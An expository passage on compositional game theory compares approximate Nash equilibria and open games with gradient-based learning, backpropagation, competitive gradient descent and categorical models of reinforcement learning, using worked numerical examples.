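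In the entry game's profile (Out, Accommodate), the entrant gets 0 by staying out and could get 1 by entering, so a maximiser would reject Out. But if we raise the payoff of Out to ½ and lower that of In to ½, the two options tie, so T_½ argmax accepts Out even though its actual payoff is 1 less than In's. Ghani proves that the options T_ε argmax accepts are at most 2ε worse than the best, and this example reaches that limit.

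Ghani's main result is about combining players. For finite sets of strategies, approximating the Nash product of two selection functions gives the same equilibria as approximating each function and then taking the Nash product:

T_ε(s ⊠ t) = T_ε s ⊠ T_ε t.

Ghani found this surprising, since there was no particular reason to expect approximation to preserve the structure of a game. The paper uses the older definition of open games and doesn't cite Capucci's redesign. The result still applies to Capucci's player systems under the constant closing when the selection rules ignore the current strategy, because the fixed points of such a system are exactly the Nash product. A modeller can replace each maximiser with an approximate one, and the fixed points will be approximate equilibria of the whole game.

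For games played in succession, Ghani proves that every approximate equilibrium of the whole game consists of approximate equilibria of its stages, provided that coplay doesn't magnify differences between payoffs. The converse may not hold, because each stage's strategy might be optimal after its own small change to the payoffs, while no single change to the payoffs of the final outcomes works for both stages.

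## The comparison with machine learning

In the 2021 framework, neural networks had an optimiser as a separate component on the controller's wires, but games did not. Capucci's redesign gives games the same structure, which raises the question of how far the resemblance goes. Researchers had already connected game theory and machine learning in other ways.

### Earlier links

In supervised learning, a program adjusts its parameters to fit examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. In *Backprop as Functor* (2017), Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras showed how to build such learners from smaller ones. Suppose one learner feeds into another, and we have an example (a, c) for the two together. The second can train on the first one's output and c, but the first has no target, because the example doesn't include the intermediate value. Fong and colleagues therefore gave every learner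 a request function, which sends a target back to the learner before it, much as coplay sends back a payoff. They proved that, for suitable measures of error, gradient descent on the whole network gives the same updates as gradient descent on the parts with requests passing between them.

Fong and colleagues' simplest learner multiplies its input x by a parameter w. If the target is y, its request is x − w(wx − y). For w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the request is 1. They interpret a request as a corrected input that would reduce the error, but here the request would increase the error. An input of 1 gives an output of 2, which misses the target by 3, whereas the original output of 6 missed by 1. The previous learner can still use the request, because subtracting it from that learner's own output, 3, gives 2, the right derivative for its update.

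In *From open learners to open games*, Hedges (2019) proved that every learner of this kind can be turned into an open game in a way that respects composition. Each parameter behaves like a player whose best response is its updated value, so an equilibrium is a set of parameter values that training leaves unchanged. Some open games don't come from learners, because a game's context includes the feedback for every possible outcome, while a learner uses only the feedback for the actual one. Hedges suggested that this difference was the "sole significant distinction" between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory.

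Hedges also tried replacing argmax with a single step of gradient descent in a model of two firms that choose how much to produce. Repeated steps converged quickly to the market equilibrium, although the program was not formally an instance of the theorem.

### Backpropagation in Capucci's terms

Capucci distinguishes learners from games differently. In the July 2022 slides, Capucci describes backpropagation, the standard way of sending feedback through a neural network, as already counterfactual. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, but a loss of 0.5 doesn't determine which way the output should move. The learner also needs information about how the loss would change if the output moved a little in each direction. A covector contains this information because it is a linear function that assigns a rate of change to every small move from a point.

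The functor T* does for learning what P* does for games. It sends a smooth map f, meaning one that we can differentiate as often as we like, to a lens. The forward part is f. The backward part is the reverse derivative, which takes a covector at f(x) and returns a covector at x. To value a small move at x, it works out the resulting small move at f(x) and applies the original covector to that. So P* composes a payoff function with f, and T* composes a covector with the derivative of f. (The lenses are slightly more general than before, because the moves available at one point are different objects from the moves available at another.)

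Take the model f(ω, x) = ωx with ω = 2, x = 3, a target of 5 and the loss ½(f − 5)². Training then goes as follows:

1. The forward pass gives an output of 6 and a loss of 0.5.
2. At 6, the loss changes at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1 per unit of output. This is the covector that starts the backward pass.
3. Small moves dω and dx change the output by 3dω + 2dx, so the reverse derivative returns the covector 3dω + 2dx.
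4. The 3 goes up to the controller, and the 2 goes back to whatever produced x. (This is the same 2 that the request encoded above.)

Turning a covector into a move requires a metric, which measures the length of moves and so determines which direction is steepest. With the ordinary metric on the number line, the covector 3 becomes the vector 3, which points uphill. A descent step of rate 0.1 goes the other way and gives ω = 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The output is now 5.1, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to 0.005.

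The calculation of the step did not use the value 0.5, and Capucci makes the same point about losses in general. The regret closing likewise keeps only differences in payoff.

### The correspondences

Capucci sets out the parallel in a table with five rows. Here it is with examples, which come from the entrant in the entry game at (Out, Fight) and from the calculation above:

| Games | Gradient-based learning |
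|---|---|
| Strategies: Out and In | Parameters: the values of ω |
| Deviations: sets of strategies, such as {Out} | Vectors: small moves, such as −0.3 |
| Payoff functions: Out ↦ 0, In ↦ −1 | Covectors: 3 per unit of ω |
| Precomposition: u ↦ u∘f | Reverse derivative: 1 ↦ 3dω + 2dx |
| Selection function: payoff function ↦ {Out} | Sharp map: covector 3 ↦ vector 3 |

The top row contains what the controller sends down into the arena. The deviations and vectors are the ways the controller could change what it sends, and the payoff functions and covectors are the feedback it uses to evaluate those changes.

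The match is closest for precomposition and the reverse derivative, since in both cases the forward map determines the backward one.

The last row describes the component on top of the arena. The sharp map, written ♯, turns a covector into a vector. Like a selection function, it depends on a choice the arena doesn't determine. For a game, that choice is the player's rule, and for a learner, it is the metric. If we counted every move of ω as twice as long, the covector 3 would become the vector ¾ and training would take smaller steps.

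### What splitting loses

A stage that sends feedback both up and back splits a function of joint changes into two functions of separate changes. In the example, the joint covector 3dω + 2dx splits into 3dω (by setting dx to 0) and 2dx (by setting dω to 0), which add up to the original. Every linear function can be recovered this way, so T* loses no information when it splits feedback. Capucci considers this the crucial difference from games, where the Nashator loses information.

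We can see the loss by trying to add up the slices in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At mutual defection player 1 gets 1. Switching to cooperation would cost player 1 1 point, and a switch by player 2 would bring player 1 another 4. If these changes simply added up, mutual cooperation would pay 1 − 1 + 4 = 4, but it pays 3. The difference comes from the two moves together, so neither slice contains it. (With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from *Compositional Game Theory*, the sum happens to give the right answer, but nothing in the slices tells the players so.)

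For a network, then, it makes no difference whether we lift the layers separately or all at once, and a coalition of layers is no different from a set of competing ones. We also don't need to know in advance which decisions belong together. Network designers often use one parameter in several places, much as a player in a game may move twice. Fong and colleagues show that we can add up the feedback such a parameter receives from each place. If the output is ω × ω × x, each use of ω contributes ωx, and the sum, 2ωx, is the derivative of ω²x. In a game, adding the two payoff functions of a player who moves twice would not restore the missing information about changing both moves at once.

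T* avoids this problem only because covectors omit interactions. In the example, lowering ω to 5/3 or lowering x to 2.5 would bring the output to the target of 5, but doing both would give about 4.2. The covector 3dω + 2dx does not include this interaction.

### Competitive gradient descent

Interactions matter more when parts of a system have opposing objectives. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces imitation data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. The simplest training method updates each network along its own gradient, but this can cycle or diverge.

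For instance, suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise xy and player 2 chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). From (1, 1), a simultaneous gradient step with learning rate 0.2 leads to (0.8, 1.2), which is further from the equilibrium.

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, replace these separate steps with the solution of a small game. Near the current point, they approximate each player's loss using gradients and mixed second derivatives, which measure how one player's move changes the other's gradient. They add a penalty for long moves and take the Nash equilibrium of this local game as the next step. In the example, the moves Δx and Δy must satisfy

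Δx = −0.2(1 + Δy) and Δy = 0.2(1 + Δx).

The solution leads to about (0.77, 1.15), which is closer to the equilibrium.

In a remark he added for publication, Capucci says that this method amounts to a different way of splitting T*, based on the tensor product. He says that this split loses information, as the Nashator does, and that the resulting learners behave as if they were competing, which suits GANs better.

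The remark identifies the right ingredient. The tensor product of two spaces of covectors consists of bilinear functions, which take one move from each player and are linear in each, and the mixed second derivatives have this form. But Schäfer and Anandkumar don't use category theory, and Capucci doesn't derive their algorithm from the alternative split. T* also doesn't supply the mixed derivatives, which require differentiating a second time.

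The comparison with the Nashator is less convincing. If we hold the other player's move fixed in the local game, as the Nashator would, we get ordinary gradient steps, which moved away from the equilibrium above. Schäfer and Anandkumar show that, for small enough steps, their method is the limit of a series of approximations that starts with ordinary gradient steps. In the second approximation, each player expects the other to take an ordinary gradient step. In the third, each expects the other to have anticipated this, and so on.

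Their evidence on GANs is also thin. They trained a simple GAN on two-dimensional data with two clusters. At all four step sizes they tried, their method approximated the data reasonably well and three rival methods diverged. They don't rule out that better tuning would stop the rivals from diverging. The test supports their claim that the method is robust, but it provides little evidence about large GANs.

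### Where the analogy strains

Covectors assign values to vectors, and the sharp map returns a vector. In games the types don't match in this way, because payoff functions assign values to strategies and selection functions return sets of strategies. Capucci acknowledges the mismatch and sketches a repair, which is to value a set by adding up the values of its members. A payoff function on strategies then determines a value for every set, just as a linear function is determined by its values on basis vectors. But it is hard to see what such a sum means for a player. In the state Out, the incumbent gets 2 from either Fight or Accommodate, so the set containing both would be worth 4, even though the incumbent can only get 2.

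The formula for the sharp map has a different problem. Capucci writes it as an argmax, which makes it look like a selection function:

u♯ = argmax u(v)/‖v‖,

where v ranges over the possible moves and ‖v‖ is the length of v. But doubling v doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. With the covector 3, every positive v scores 3, so the formula picks a direction without picking a length.

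A formula that Schäfer and Anandkumar use to explain ordinary gradient descent does better. It describes a step of rate η as the move v that minimises u(v) + ‖v‖²/2η. In the example this is 3v + 5v², which is lowest at v = −0.3, the step from 2 to 1.7. So gradient descent does have the form of a selection rule, but with a penalty for moving far.

The learner needs that penalty because its feedback is reliable only nearby. The covector predicts that the loss changes by 3 for each unit of ω:

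| New value of ω | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.3 | −0.255 |
| 1.7 | −0.9 | −0.495 |
| 1 | −3 | +1.5 |

A player in one of Capucci's games would receive the loss for every value of ω and could go straight to 5/3, where the loss is zero. A learner stops wherever the covector is zero, which may be only a local minimum, whereas a maximising player stops only if no alternative is better.

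Learners and games both need one more component before they can run step by step. For learners, Capucci adds a lens that moves the parameter in the chosen direction for a fixed time. For games, he suggests a map from Pow(Ω) to Ω that picks the next strategy to try from the acceptable ones. This map has to break ties and return a strategy even when a player accepts none.

### A theory in outline

The abstract of the first version described feedback in games as "reverse-mode differentiation", the general technique behind backpropagation. In the published version, Capucci calls it "a form of backpropagation". The new wording is safer because a choice between Out and In has no derivative, but the conclusion still describes the machinery as analogous to reverse-mode differentiation.

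Capucci outlines a general theory that would cover both cases, but he hasn't yet worked it out. It has four ingredients, which the slides call states, changes, values and valuations. For a learner, these are points, tangent vectors, losses and covectors. For a game, they are positions, deviations, payoffs and payoff functions. Capucci suggests that the basic structure is a functor that assigns a type of feedback to each type of state and a backward map to each forward map. Derivatives would then be one especially well-behaved example.

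In the first version, Capucci also considered a third column in the table for systems that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but wrote that it was not yet clear how this would work. The published version leaves out the column and lists the theory of backpropagation as future work.

### Learners that only get rewards

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for any such theory. A reinforcement learner acts in an environment it doesn't know and receives a reward for the action it took, but no derivative and no information about the rewards other actions would have earned. Rodríguez Sakamoto (2025), in *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning*, uses Richard Sutton's term "evaluative feedback" for this. An entrant that learned this way and always stayed out would never discover the payoff from entering.

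Many reinforcement learners therefore try random actions some of the time and keep a table, Q, of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. In an algorithm known as SARSA, the learner takes action a in state s, receives the reward r, arrives in state s′ and chooses its next action a′. It then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where γ is a discount factor. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and Q(s′, a′) = 10, the target is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old estimate of 8 becomes 8.2, and the rest of the table stays the same.

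Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, began with the easier case of a known environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function V estimates the long-run reward of following it from each state. To improve the estimate for a state x, we add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. This calculation has the shape of a lens, whose forward part finds the next state and whose backward part turns v into the reward plus γv. A functor K then converts the lens into an operation on whole value functions:

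V ↦ (x ↦ backward(x, V(forward(x)))).

Capucci's slides use the same formula to send payoff functions back through a game that has its own coplay function.

*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) extended this to SARSA. Its lens takes the sample (s, a, r, s′, a′) as a parameter. The forward part outputs (s′, a′), and the backward part turns v into r + γv. Applying K gives a function that looks up Q(s′, a′) and returns the target, together with the pair (s, a) whose entry needs updating. This function becomes the backward part of a second lens, which represents the learner's model. The forward part of the second lens turns Q into a policy.

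The first lens returns only a target because, as Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto note, updates to single entries don't come directly from K. An update with a learning rate uses two old entries, Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′), but an operation that comes from K can look up only one old entry for each new entry.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto "very informally" compare the output to a covector, and credit this geometric view to David Jaz Myers's work on systems theory and to unpublished work in progress by Capucci. In the thesis, Rodríguez Sakamoto treats the output as part of a tangent vector, but notes that a covector may be more correct. Both comparisons are loose, since in the numerical example the output is 10, the target, while the estimate changes by only 0.2.

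Learners also have to improve their policies by choosing in each state the action with the highest estimated value. Rodríguez Sakamoto proves that this step doesn't come from K. Suppose that going left leads to a state worth 5 and going up to one worth 3. The learner has to look up both values to choose between them, but K again allows it to look up only one. In Capucci's construction, a separate component, the selection lens, also compares the options.
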